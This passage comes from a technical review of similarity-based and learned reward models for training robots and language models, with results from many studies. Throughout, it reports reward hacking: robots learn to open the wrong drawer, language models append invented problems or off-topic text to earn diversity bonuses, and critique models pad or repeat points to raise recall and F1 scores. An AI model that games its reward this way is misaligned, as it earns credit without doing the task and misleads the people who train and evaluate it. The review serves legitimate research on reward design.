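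The score rose between the first and last frames in all six recordings, but the penalty for similarity to the first frame makes this easy. The first frame has a cosine of 1 with itself. If a later frame has a cosine of 0.95 with it, the second term improves by 0.015, and the total rises unless similarity to the goal text falls by more than 0.021. Opening the wrong drawer also changes the picture, so it would probably improve the second term by about as much. The recordings couldn't test this because they included no failed attempts.

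*Reward-Zero* then adds the similarity signal to a hand-written reward that already measures progress. In its training curves, a four-legged robot walking to a target learned faster and succeeded more often with the extra signal. This is good evidence that similarity can supplement a working reward on a task with large visible changes, but not that it could replace one, because the hand-written reward still defined the task.

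### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement is about whether success depends on the order of events. A single image can show that a robot is kneeling, and how it got there doesn't matter. But to escape from a room in Montezuma's Revenge, an agent has to fetch the key before it tries the door, and an image of the agent at the door looks much the same whether or not it has done so. Baumli and colleagues' tasks are closer to kneeling in this respect, since a frame of an open app is enough to show success. Sontakke and colleagues did train agents to perform movements, but the movements were short, and they needed an encoder that had learned from video.

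Dang and Edelkamp (2023), in *CLIP-Motion*, tested the role of order more directly. They fine-tuned CLIP to recognise movements from pairs of consecutive frames, and wrote an ordered list of movements for each of six Meta-World tasks. In the drawer task, for example, the agent has to reach the handle, hook it, pull, and get the drawer open. Each movement earns a larger reward than the one before. Agents trained this way did better than agents whose reward came from a CLIP model fine-tuned to match single frames with a description of the goal. But the method also needed 100,000 labelled samples per task, including failed attempts, so knowledge of order may not be the only reason for the gain.

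The tasks also differ in how easily the agent can reach a plausible wrong outcome. The humanoid results suggest that this matters even among static poses. A robot asked to cross its arms can score highly by just standing, but the splits have no equally easy substitute. The games offer many such substitutes, because every long task contains partial steps that look relevant and are easier than the whole task. No experiment described here changed the available wrong outcomes while keeping the task and encoder fixed, so this explanation rests mainly on the pattern across tasks and on optimisation theory.

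The same problem appears with rewards that don't use cosine similarity. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) prompted a generative vision-language model to check whether a robot had fitted a nut onto a peg. The model often output "yes" when the robot had only picked up the nut. In five training runs the reward rose, but the robot never completed the task. The error let the robot earn the reward in training without doing the harder part of the task, though it may look harmless in a single video because picking up the nut is a necessary step.

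There is more direct evidence that the pictures themselves matter too. Changing the humanoid's colours raised success from 36% to 91% with the same task, encoder and formula. Minigrid's coloured triangles and squares look much less like the photographs CLIP learned from, and two separate groups got poor results there. Phone screenshots are common on the web, which may have helped Baumli and colleagues. But realistic pictures wouldn't solve everything. Huang and colleagues' encoder was highly accurate on Crafter's recordings after fine-tuning, yet the agents still did badly, and their artificial rewards, which didn't use pictures at all, also failed. Encoder size may also explain some failed replications, since anyone who had tried the kneeling task with one of the three smaller CLIP models would have concluded that the method doesn't work.

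The two studies measured different things. Rocamonde and colleagues tested whether training on similarity could produce a pose, and judged the best of four runs. They did not compare similarity with another reward, and for a pose like the lotus position nobody had written one. Huang and colleagues tested whether rewarding similarity worked better than rewarding novelty when training was limited, averaging the results over every subtask. They trained agents for 1 million frames in two of the games and 8 million in Montezuma's Revenge, which takes about 1 billion to master. A reward could easily pass the first test and fail the second. Huang and colleagues describe such a case in Montezuma's Revenge, where an earlier language-based reward had helped agents with individual subtasks, but agents struggled with the full game.

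## Reward models trained on robot success and progress

A developer could avoid similarity scores by training a network to judge whether the robot did the task. In 2026 two research groups released general-purpose networks of this kind, RoboReward and Robometer. Each is a generative vision-language model trained further on robot recordings labelled for success or progress, and neither computes cosine similarity. Both improve on earlier reward models but still reward a robot for opening the wrong drawer.

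### RoboReward

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to score a video of a robot's whole attempt from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means nothing relevant to the instruction changed, and 5 means the final state meets every requirement. They chose this scale after tests in simulation, where robots learned faster when a trained model scored their progress than when it scored them only as pass or fail.

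Most public robot recordings show successful demonstrations, and a network trained only on successes does not learn to give low scores. Lee and colleagues therefore created failed and partly successful examples from successful recordings. They cut some videos short, so that the robot stops partway, and kept others intact but changed the instruction. For example, a recording of a robot putting a pepper into a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot and a partly successful attempt to put the pepper on a shelf. They also included real failures that people had scored, for a total of about 45,000 training examples.

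Changing the instruction can produce the hard negative that matters here, a video of the upper drawer opening paired with the instruction "open the middle drawer". But the method doesn't guarantee such examples, because a language model chooses the new instruction and can more easily create a clear failure by naming a different action, as in the example of cleaning the pot.

The researchers tested 22 models on 2,831 attempts with human-checked labels. RoboReward 8B was off by 0.665 points on average, compared with 0.892 for the same model before this training. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini came second with 0.691, and Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, scored 0.906. In simulation, reward models with lower errors also trained better robots, with a correlation of 0.83. But an average can hide one kind of failure. If wrong-object attempts make up 5% of a test and a model gives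 all of them a 5 instead of a 1, its average error rises by only 0.2.

RoboReward 8B also worked as a reward on a real robot arm. The arm's success rate rose from 5% to 50% for moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10% to 80% for opening a drawer. When a person gave the rewards instead, the rates reached 75% and 90%. The drawer task was "pull the drawer out", and there was no second drawer to open by mistake.

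### Robometer

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, collected over a million recordings, including many failed attempts. Progress is hard to label in a failed attempt, because the robot may grasp an object, carry it halfway and drop it. It's much easier to say that a successful attempt is better than a failed one, so they trained a 4-billion-parameter model partly on comparisons. Its training loss has three parts:

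$$L=L_{\text{progress}}+L_{\text{success}}+L_{\text{preference}}$$

The progress target for frame $t$ of a successful recording with $T$ frames is $t/T$. The success target is 1 at the last frame and 0 before it. For preference, the model receives two videos and one instruction and predicts which video shows the instruction carried out better. If it assigns probability $p$ to the better video, the loss is $-\ln p$.

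Some comparisons pair a success with a failure at the same task, and others pair a normal recording with one that runs partly backwards. A third kind pairs recordings of two different tasks. The video that doesn't match the instruction gets a progress target of 0, to train the model to give no credit for doing the wrong task well. But the researchers draw these pairs from across the whole collection, so the two videos will usually show different rooms and objects. The model can then pick the right video by topic, as CLIP can with random negatives, and would rarely have to distinguish between two drawers of the same chest.

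Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on new recordings from three institutions, partly by having it rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. They measured the ranking with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for no relation. Robometer scored 0.64, and the two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47. Training Robometer on progress alone gave 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed recordings raised it to 0.64.

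Liang and colleagues also used both models to train a real robot arm that started with a 20% success rate. The rate rose to 85% with Robometer and 55% with RoboReward. They attribute the difference to how RoboReward scored on-topic failures. It often gave its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. They found Robometer more reliable but acknowledge that its training data may not cover the full range of robot failures.

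### Training on Robometer opens more wrong drawers

Luo and colleagues then tested Robometer in a scene with several drawers. They began with a simulated robot that had learned only from demonstrations. It opened the middle drawer, as instructed, in 17.2% of attempts and pulled out the upper one instead in 14.1%. Each training run used 5,040 attempts, and the reward was Robometer's estimated probability of success at the end of the attempt. As a control, they repeated the training with a true completion reward, which the simulator calculated from how far the middle drawer had opened. They then tested every trained policy on the same 512 starting conditions:

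| Reward | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The small rise under true completion could be due to chance. Wrong-object failures increased in all five runs on Robometer's success probability and in all three runs on each of the other learned rewards. Repeating the comparison between Robometer and true completion with three new runs each gave the same result. The robot, task and training method were the same throughout, so the reward must have caused the difference.

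The table leaves out attempts in which the robot opened both drawers, because these count as successes. When Luo and colleagues counted every attempt that pulled the upper drawer out further, the rate rose by 15.7 points with Robometer and by 5.0 with true completion.

Robometer's published recipe penalizes the robot for each step and ends the attempt when the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. On a separate set of recorded attempts, the estimate passed 0.6 in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. It also passed earlier in the failures, on average at step 236 of 300, compared with step 295 in the successes. A robot could therefore get more reward by opening the wrong drawer, because it would be penalized for fewer steps.

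In five runs with a different starting policy and drawer layout, 302 attempts that had previously failed in ways other than wrong-object failure became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. The reweighting formula predicts this pattern when low-scoring failures are common. Wrong-object failures rose less in these runs, by 3.8 points, but the starting policy had already been trained on both reward models.

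Finally, they ran the policies on a physical Franka robot arm with a real chest of drawers, without further training. Each row covers 120 trials:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14-point gap in wrong-object failures between the two trained policies has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so one policy fairly clearly has fewer of these failures, though how many fewer is uncertain.

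### How good accuracy hid the problem

Before this training began, Robometer's AUROC for telling successes from all failures was 0.850 on the starting policy's 512 attempts. For telling successes from wrong-object failures, it was only 0.539, barely better than guessing.

Both numbers can be true because AUROC is an average over pairs of one success and one failure. If a share $w$ of the failures are wrong-object failures, the total is, as Luo and colleagues show, a weighted average of two separate AUROCs:

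$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{all failures}}=w\times\text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong-object}}+(1-w)\times\text{AUROC}_{\text{other}}$$

The starting policy produced 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, so $w$ is 72/424, or 0.17. Robometer's AUROC against the other failures was 0.914, which gives

$$0.17\times0.539+0.83\times0.914=0.850$$

The total would have risen only to 0.93 if Robometer had separated successes from wrong-object failures perfectly, and it would still have been 0.76 if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success. A developer who looked only at the total could easily have missed even that worst case.

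Something close to that happened with the other starting policy. Across all attempts recorded in that experiment, the total AUROC was 0.813, but the AUROC against wrong-object failures was 0.372, so Robometer usually scored the wrong drawer higher. Thirteen of the 16 highest-scoring attempts were wrong-object failures.

Luo and colleagues then looked for the cause by changing only the instruction. They took 3,584 recorded attempts and had Robometer score the same frames again. Its average success probabilities were:

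| Instruction given to Robometer | Robot had opened the middle drawer | Robot had opened the upper drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.012 | 0.017 |

Robometer clearly distinguishes opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but it doesn't use the word that specifies which drawer. Its score for opening the middle drawer even rose when the instruction was to open the top one. RoboReward 8B made the same mistake by a smaller margin, giving 4.91 out of 5 for the middle drawer and 4.83 for the top drawer when the instruction was to open the top one. Both models were trained to judge progress or success, but on this task their scores mostly measure topical relevance.

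### Predicting which cube the robot would stack

The drawer results could still be a peculiarity of one scene, so Luo and colleagues also made predictions, before training, about the task of stacking a red cube and ignoring a decoy. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so when the researchers swapped the cubes, it usually stacked the other one. When the decoy was nearly red, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, whichever cube that was. The researchers therefore predicted that training would favour the second position:

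| Position of the red cube | Decoy | Prediction | Wrong-object stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | nearly red | increase | 20% → 69% |
| Second | nearly red | no increase | 18% → 0% |
| First | nearly red in some attempts, blue in others | no increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were right. With the simulator's true success signal as the reward, wrong-object stacks disappeared even in the arrangement where Robometer had increased them.

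Training on Robometer raised success above 80% in the other two arrangements, but for different reasons. With the red cube in the second position, the bias towards that position happened to favour the right cube. A developer who tested only this arrangement might wrongly conclude that Robometer could tell the cubes apart. With a blue decoy, Robometer's scores did depend more on colour than on position. The policy made one choice of position for both decoys, so the stronger preference in the blue cases decided the outcome in the nearly red ones too. (Luo and colleagues also turned this reasoning into a check to run before training and a repair to the reward.)

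### A similarity reward in the same tests

Luo and colleagues ran a smaller set of experiments that included LIV, an encoder for robot tasks from 2023 that places images and text in one space. Its reward was the cosine similarity between the last frame and the instruction. To keep these runs simple, they froze the robot's policy and trained only the choice among 24 fixed noise inputs, each of which leads to somewhat different movements. They then counted the tests in which wrong-object failures clearly rose:

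| Task | LIV | Robometer |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Stack the red cube, nearly red decoy | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| Stack the red cube, blue decoy | 4 of 4 | 0 of 5 |

With the blue decoy, training on LIV's reward reduced success from 32% to 6% over four runs and increased wrong-object stacks from 28% to 69%, while the average cosine rose only from −0.170 to −0.163. Training on true success instead raised success to 88% but lowered the cosine to −0.177. LIV therefore gave a lower score to a policy that usually did the task than to one that rarely did.

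Robometer did just as badly on the drawers in these experiments, where success fell from 19% to 7% and wrong-object failures rose from 18% to 83%. LIV avoided that increase, but success barely changed, so it wasn't a useful reward there either. These results don't support a general ranking of the two kinds of reward, because each failed on a task where the other avoided the problem.

### General-purpose models as judges

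A developer could also prompt a large general-purpose model to rate the robot's progress, without any special training. Lee and colleagues show how this went wrong with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. In one attempt to pull out a drawer, the gripper ended up beside the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the model gave it 5 out of 5. Its description of the video had the gripper closing around the handle and pulling. It also gave 5 out of 5 when the robot was apparently still holding the toy monkey above the towel. In another attempt the drawer opened, but the model gave it only 2. The model described the objects well but got the decisive event wrong each time.

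In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) used such judgements to train robots on 40 tasks. The robots started with random movements, and a model's progress estimates were their only reward. The robots reached a 50% success rate on seven tasks with GPT-5 as the judge and on five with Gemini. Most failures were reward hacking, in which the estimated progress was high but the robot hadn't done the task.

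The researchers then reviewed 100 attempts by hand and sorted the judges' errors by main cause. In 42% of GPT-5's errors, it reported a success that hadn't happened, such as a grasp when the gripper was only near the object. In another 18%, it gave credit because the scene looked consistent with the goal, such as when the gripper was next to a handle. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro were 38% and 20%. These percentages are rough because the 100 attempts were spread over several models.

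SOLE-R1, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, writes out what has changed before it estimates progress. Robots trained on it reached 50% success on 24 tasks, and only 9% of its errors were reports of success that hadn't happened. It also distinguished right from wrong objects well in recorded attempts. But when its developers used it to steer a pretrained robot towards one goal in a cluttered scene, success rose only from 2% to 12%.

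Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. In *FlowBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 94.2% of questions about spatial relations correctly, compared with 87.2% for people, although the model and the people answered different sets of questions. Other abilities are less advanced. *HumanSightBench* (2026) ranks GPT-6 Astra first in 11 of 21 visual abilities, but the best score by any model was 50.0% on visual reasoning and 45.3% on recognising text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 errors that 24 models made on difficult images. The most common were missing a decisive visual cue (21%) and misidentifying an object, person or role (20%). Either error could lead a judge to reward the wrong drawer. These tests use fixed questions, however, whereas a robot in training makes thousands of attempts and learns from any that the judge overrates.

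### Missing failures in the training data

The drawer results show that similarity scoring isn't the only cause, because Robometer and RoboReward don't use it. Luo and colleagues blame Robometer's training data and recommend adding hard negatives in which a robot performs the same action on another object in the scene.

The other studies partly support this explanation. When Lee and colleagues trained their smaller model without the artificial failures, its average error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. But much of their benchmark consists of failures generated by the same method, so the comparison favours the model trained on such failures. On a part of the benchmark with real robot failures, the error hardly changed (0.806 when trained with the artificial failures and 0.797 without).

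Schroeder and colleagues retrained SOLE-R1 on successful recordings and reversed versions of them, leaving out the more realistic failures. Reward hacking then became more common in robot training, with robots earning reward for hovering near an object or lining up with it. But it also became more common when the researchers kept the failures and removed general training in spatial reasoning, so leaving out failures isn't the whole explanation.

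The most direct evidence comes from a much simpler model, a small classifier that Luo and colleagues trained on 384 drawer attempts, which the simulator labelled as successes or failures. It separated successes from wrong-object failures with an AUROC of 0.862, while Robometer scored 0.372 on the same attempts. Robots trained on the classifier's output improved their success rate by 15.8 points with no increase in wrong-object failures. The robot's cameras therefore captured the difference between the drawers, and a simple model could learn it from suitable examples. But the classifier works only for this task, and it used different cameras from Robometer.

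RoboReward gives some reason for doubt, because it still confused the drawers even though its training included changed instructions. It may have seen too few wrong-drawer examples. Lee and colleagues also kept the visual part of the model fixed during training, so more examples might not have helped if that part's output barely reflected which drawer was open. None of these studies tested this directly by retraining Robometer with many wrong-drawer examples and repeating the experiment.

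This confusion probably has at least two causes. A similarity reward can confuse relevance with correctness because it measures how strongly a video and an instruction are associated. A model trained to judge success can do the same if its training includes too few on-topic failures, because it can then get most examples right by recognising the topic.

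## Language models trained on text similarity

A program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem, but a translation, summary or explanation has many acceptable versions, and an exact match with any one is rare. Developers who train language models on such tasks therefore often reward closeness to a reference text. Measuring closeness also takes little computation. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) report that word overlap can score answers up to 48 times faster than a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which answer people prefer. *Shaping Explanations* presents cosine similarity as a practical alternative to using another language model to judge answers.

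Some tasks require both a final answer that can be checked exactly and reasoning that can be written in many ways. *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (2026) trains models to answer questions about medical images. It gives one reward for a final answer that exactly matches the correct one and another for reasoning steps whose embeddings resemble those of a reference solution. Other work rewards similarity across the whole text. A rising reward then doesn't show that the model is right more often, so readers need to check whether the researchers also measured correctness separately.

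### Imitating a stronger model

*PGSRM* trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to imitate GPT-4o mini's answers on five short tasks: mixing colours, finding antonyms, sorting words into categories, copying text, and turning a positive sentence into a negative one. In one set of runs, the reward was the cosine similarity between the two models' answers, with negative values set to zero. In the other set, the reward was 1 if the answer passed a checker written for the task and 0 otherwise. Each run continued for 100,000 answers.

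The pass-or-fail reward stayed near zero on all five tasks because GPT-2 almost never produced an answer that passed. The similarity reward rose to 0.7–0.8 for antonyms, 0.35–0.5 for categories and 0.6–0.8 for copying.

These figures are the training rewards. Every task also had a checker, but the paper doesn't report how many of the similarity-trained models' answers passed. In the copying task, a perfect copy has a cosine of 1, so an average of 0.6–0.8 means at least some copies were wrong. The antonym score is harder to interpret because embeddings may place "hot" close to "cold", since the two words appear in similar contexts. A model that repeated the word it was given could then earn much of the reward.

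In the sentence task, the reward jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there, while the variety of GPT-2's output fell almost to zero. The paper suggests that GPT-2 had found a group of similar negative sentences that scored well and kept using them. It also warns that generic answers can exploit this kind of reward. The experiment is good evidence that a weak model can learn from a graded reward, but it doesn't show how often the answers became correct.

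### Tibetan translations and headlines

*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* describes training Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines, and it reports measurements other than the reward. The model first trained briefly to imitate 5,000 examples. It then trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method that here generated eight answers to each prompt and reinforced the above-average ones. The reward combined the thresholded cosine described in the first section with a check that the answer didn't mix languages.

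For translation, this raised the word-overlap score BLEU from 0.40 to 0.45, and the cosine from 0.56 to 0.72. The researchers then compared the result with a model that had learned from the full data by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the reference word by word. GPT-5.2 judged pairs of outputs without knowing which model had written them, and a Chinese reading test measured how much the models had forgotten:

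| Task and training | Word overlap | Cosine | Preferred by GPT-5.2 | Chinese reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, imitation | 0.60 | 0.83 | 59.2% | 41.8 |
| Translation, similarity reward | 0.45 | 0.72 | 33.5% | 47.0 |
| Headlines, imitation | 0.31 | 0.65 | 35.1% | 44.2 |
| Headlines, similarity reward | 0.25 | 0.64 | 51.2% | 45.1 |

The model trained by imitation translated better than the model trained to raise cosine similarity, and even got a higher cosine similarity. The similarity reward did better on headlines, where a good answer can differ a lot from the reference.

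The model trained on similarity also retained more of its ability in Chinese, which the paper attributes to rewarding meaning instead of exact wording. But imitation training made three passes through the data, while reinforcement learning made only one and used a learning rate 40 times smaller. Smaller changes to the network could explain much of the difference, regardless of the reward.

Without the language check, the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese. The researchers had expected a multilingual encoder to reward such mixtures, since it places a sentence close to its translation. However, they give a figure for only one run without the check, which used a reward that combined BLEU and the cosine. That run ended with a cosine of only 0.23, compared with 0.62 when they added the check. A model that had learned to exploit the encoder should have ended with a high cosine, so this looks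 more like failed training than reward hacking.

The gains on headlines are probably real, because the overlap scores and GPT-5.2's preferences don't depend on the reward's encoder. But neither measure counts how often a translation changed a name, a number or a negation, and the encoder may well have missed such changes.

### Tool calls

A call to a software tool is much closer to having a definite answer. The model has to name a function and fill in its arguments, such as a web address or a quantity. But requiring an exact match can still reject a good call. *STAR* (Ni, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that checks whether a website runs WordPress. The model supplied the right address but left out an optional argument that appeared in the reference, and a pass-or-fail reward gave it 0. In another case, the call differed from the reference only in using "a4" instead of "A4".

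Their reward compares the model's call $p$ with the reference call $g$ one argument at a time:

$$\text{sim}(p,g)=\frac{\sum_{k}s(p_k,g_k)}{\text{number of different arguments in the two calls}}$$

The sum runs over the arguments that both calls include, and the function names must match. For text, $s$ is ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. For numbers and true-or-false values, $s$ is 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The WordPress call scores 0.5, because one of its two arguments is present and correct, and the "a4" call scores 1.

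Ni and colleagues tested the rewards on a model with 0.6 billion parameters that had first learned from a larger one. The two benchmarks score function calls separately from the training reward:

| Training reward | BFCLv3 | ACEBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 39.0 |
| Pass or fail | 51.1 | 35.7 |
| Graded similarity | 51.7 | 53.0 |

On BFCLv3, the two rewards did about equally well. On ACEBench, which requires calls in a format absent from the training data, the similarity reward did far better, and the pass-or-fail reward made the model worse.

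This is strong evidence that a graded reward can improve correctness, but the reward uses word overlap and exact matches, not embeddings. The experiment also doesn't compare similarity with a reliable test of correctness, because a check that rejects "a4" measures agreement with one reference.

Even with exact matching on numbers, a response with a wrong number can earn part of the reward. If the model orders 13 pens instead of 12, the quantity earns 0 but the product name earns 1, so the call gets 0.5. When the right response is a sentence instead of a call, the whole reward is ROUGE-L. One reference in the study reads "The ICAO code for SFO is KSFO, and it has 4 runways." An answer with 5 runways would share 11 of its 12 words and score 0.92.

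### Word overlap as a reward for following instructions

Chang and colleagues used an even simpler reward on a much wider range of requests. BLEU counts how many of an answer's words also occur in the reference, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. If $p_n$ is the matching share for runs of $n$ words, then

$$\text{BLEU}=B\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $B$ is 1 unless the answer is shorter than the reference, in which case it is smaller.

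They first tested how often BLEU agrees with users about which of two answers is better. Across 889 prompts, the user had chosen the answer with the higher BLEU score 74.2% of the time, with BLEU computed from five references written by other language models. A reward model with 8 billion parameters agreed with users 76.7% of the time, and always choosing the longer answer would have agreed 65.1% of the time. BLEU's agreement depended heavily on the quality of the reference, and fell to 60.9% with a single reference from a model of 0.5 billion parameters.

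Chang and colleagues then trained three models on 5,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, for which the untrained model's answers had scored lowest. These are average scores on four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitation of the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
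| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

(The Llama model had some earlier training on the same kind of data, because it could hardly follow instructions without it.)

BLEU came close to the reward model on all three. The random reward rules out the explanation that any reinforcement learning would have helped. Chang and colleagues also got comparable results with BERTScore, which uses embeddings, so the finding probably isn't specific to word overlap.

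They made two further checks on the 7-billion-parameter model. Two of the paper's co-authors, who hadn't helped to set up the task, compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the answer from the model trained with a reward model in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. The second check used VeriScore, a program that checks each factual claim in an answer. The BLEU-trained model did better than the other two trained models on two sets of questions, and about as well as the one trained with a reward model on a third. The researchers note in a footnote that true claims don't necessarily answer the question.

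This is the best evidence that a similarity reward can make open-ended answers more accurate, since VeriScore doesn't use the references. One likely reason for the improvement is that the untrained models often failed to follow the instruction at all, as Chang and colleagues observed, and such answers overlap little with a good reference. As in the calculations on optimisation, training can replace these low-scoring failures with better answers even if the reward is poor at separating the best answers from near misses.

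Overlap can also pick up a fact when the reference contains it. In one example, a user had asked for the world's population in 2000, and the answer that shared the reference's figure of 6.1 billion and its language headings scored 0.18, compared with 0.10 for the other. But the effect of a wrong figure depends on the words around it. Take the reference "In 2000, the world population was approximately 6.1 billion people" and these two invented answers:

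| Answer | Matching single words | Pairs | Triples | Fours | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same sentence with 7.1 billion | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 8 | 0.77 |
| "About 6.1 billion people lived on Earth in 2000" | 4 of 9 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0.22 |

(The comma counts as a word, and the scores add 1 to every count so that a single zero doesn't make the result zero.) The wrong answer scores more than three times as high as the right one. The same problem arises in mathematics, where equivalent expressions can look quite different, and Chang and colleagues found that BLEU did poorly there.

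### Rewards that models exploited

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, wanted a model to give varied answers as well as good ones. They added a bonus based on the determinant of a table of similarities between the answers to one prompt. For two answers whose embeddings have length 1 and cosine $c$, the determinant is

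$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1&c\\c&1\end{pmatrix}=1-c^2$$

so the bonus grows as the answers become less alike. (In training they added 1 to each diagonal entry to keep the bonus stable.)

On school mathematics problems, they combined this bonus with a reward for a correct final answer. The model learned to solve the problem first, which earned the reward for correctness, and then add unrelated text, which increased the bonus. For example, after correctly working out that Gretchen had 110 coins, it started on a question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5.

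Chen and colleagues tried to stop this by multiplying the bonus by the cosine similarity between the prompt and the response, so that straying from the subject would reduce the bonus. The model got around this too. When asked how many hours Bobby's lunches and breaks add up to in five days, it correctly answered 5, then invented and solved a second problem about how long Bobby has to walk the dog. The addition reused the name Bobby and repeated the prompt's closing instruction word for word.

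The addition was superficially on topic but useless to the person asking. Chen and colleagues give examples of this behaviour but don't report how common it was. The behaviour disappeared when they replaced the check on the final answer with a reward model that scored the whole response.

Similarity to a reference can also fail if the measure ignores part of the answer. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two answers, write a critique and choose the better answer. With only two choices, a model can often choose correctly for bad reasons. Even when Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its critique was flawed about 26% of the time. The researchers therefore added a reward for similarity to a critique written by a person. They used a language model instead of embeddings to extract and match the points in both critiques.

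The first version rewarded recall, the share of the person's points that also appeared in the model's critique. The model began writing far too many criticisms, and its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. If a person makes three points, a list of 30 criticisms that includes all three has a recall of 1, although only a tenth of the list matches.

Wang and colleagues switched to the F1 score, which combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of the model's own points that match:

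$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The list of 30 now scores only 0.18. But late in long training runs, the model began to repeat identical criticisms, and the reward for choosing the right answer declined. Repetition can raise the score if the scorer counts every copy. Suppose a person makes two points and the model makes three, one of which matches. Then $P=1/3$, $R=1/2$ and $F_1=0.40$, below the 0.5 needed for a reward. Three more copies of the matching point raise $P$ to 4/6 and $F_1$ to 0.57. To prevent this, the researchers told the scoring model to look for repeated arguments first.

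The first problem was hard to see in a test on fixed critiques, which came from models that were not rewarded for padding their lists. Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand as sound or unsound. With Gemini 2.5 Pro doing the matching, recall agreed with 46 of these labels, more than any other method they tried. The best F1 version agreed with 45.

The method improved results when it used the F1 score and gave no similarity reward for wrong choices. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 63.4% over seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% when trained only on whether its choices were right, and 62.8% when wrong choices were also rewarded for similarity. (The paper reports the first average as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.)

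### Closeness to the prompt and closeness to a reference

Repeating the prompt maximizes a reward for similarity to the prompt without answering it, whereas a reward for similarity to a correct reference is highest for the reference itself. This helps explain the results above. The story about Bobby's dog could keep the response close to the prompt, but would have moved the response away from a reference solution that ended with the answer. Under BLEU, every added word without a match lowers $p_1$. A reference also limits the answer in ways that a prompt can't, because it contains the requested facts and format, not just the request for them.

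The reference has to be complete in the respects that matter, and the measure has to penalise additions as well as omissions. The human critiques were a reasonable target, but recall did not penalise additions.

Even with a good reference and a balanced measure, a single decisive word may hardly affect the score, as with negated sentences in the encoder tests and reversed instructions in the audit of similarity cutoffs. The effect on training depends on how else the answers vary, because GRPO usually divides rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose half the answers contain a wrong number, which lowers the score by 0.01. If the answers are otherwise identical, the standard deviation is 0.005, and right answers score 2 standard deviations above wrong ones, as they would with a perfect checker. If differences in wording add a standard deviation of 0.05, the gap shrinks to 0.2 standard deviations.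 Training then mostly teaches the model to match the reference's wording, and may start to correct the number only once the wording varies less.

Some developers add separate checks for details that similarity misses. *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (2026), which trains models that answer questions about images, combines three scores: the answer's cosine similarity to the reference answer, a network's score for whether the two texts support or contradict each other, and the overlap between the names and other entities in them. The weighted total must pass a threshold that rises during training. An answer that contradicts the reference can still pass because the scores are averaged. For example, if the cosine is 0.95, all the entities match and the contradiction check gives 0, setting every weight to one half produces a total of 0.73, which would pass a threshold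 of 0.7.

To settle the question for definite answers, researchers could train one model on embedding similarity to the right answer and an identical one on a reliable check of correctness, then compare their accuracy on new questions. None of these studies reports that comparison. The closest evidence is the arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, in which models trained with a check that also accepted nearby numbers were less accurate than models trained with an exact check. An embedding reward could do better or worse than the looser check, since numbers close in value don't necessarily have similar embeddings.

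## Changes to the reward, compared

Researchers have tried to repair these rewards by changing how training uses the score, what the scoring model learns, or what question it answers. One group instead edited the pictures the model receives. The trials used different tasks, so their success rates can't be compared directly. But Luo and colleagues offer a test that applies to all of the repairs. A repaired reward must no longer score the wrong behaviour above the attempts that behaviour could replace.

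### A check before training

The test needs only the untrained policy's attempts:

1. Run the initial policy once on the starting conditions planned for the final evaluation.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the candidate reward.
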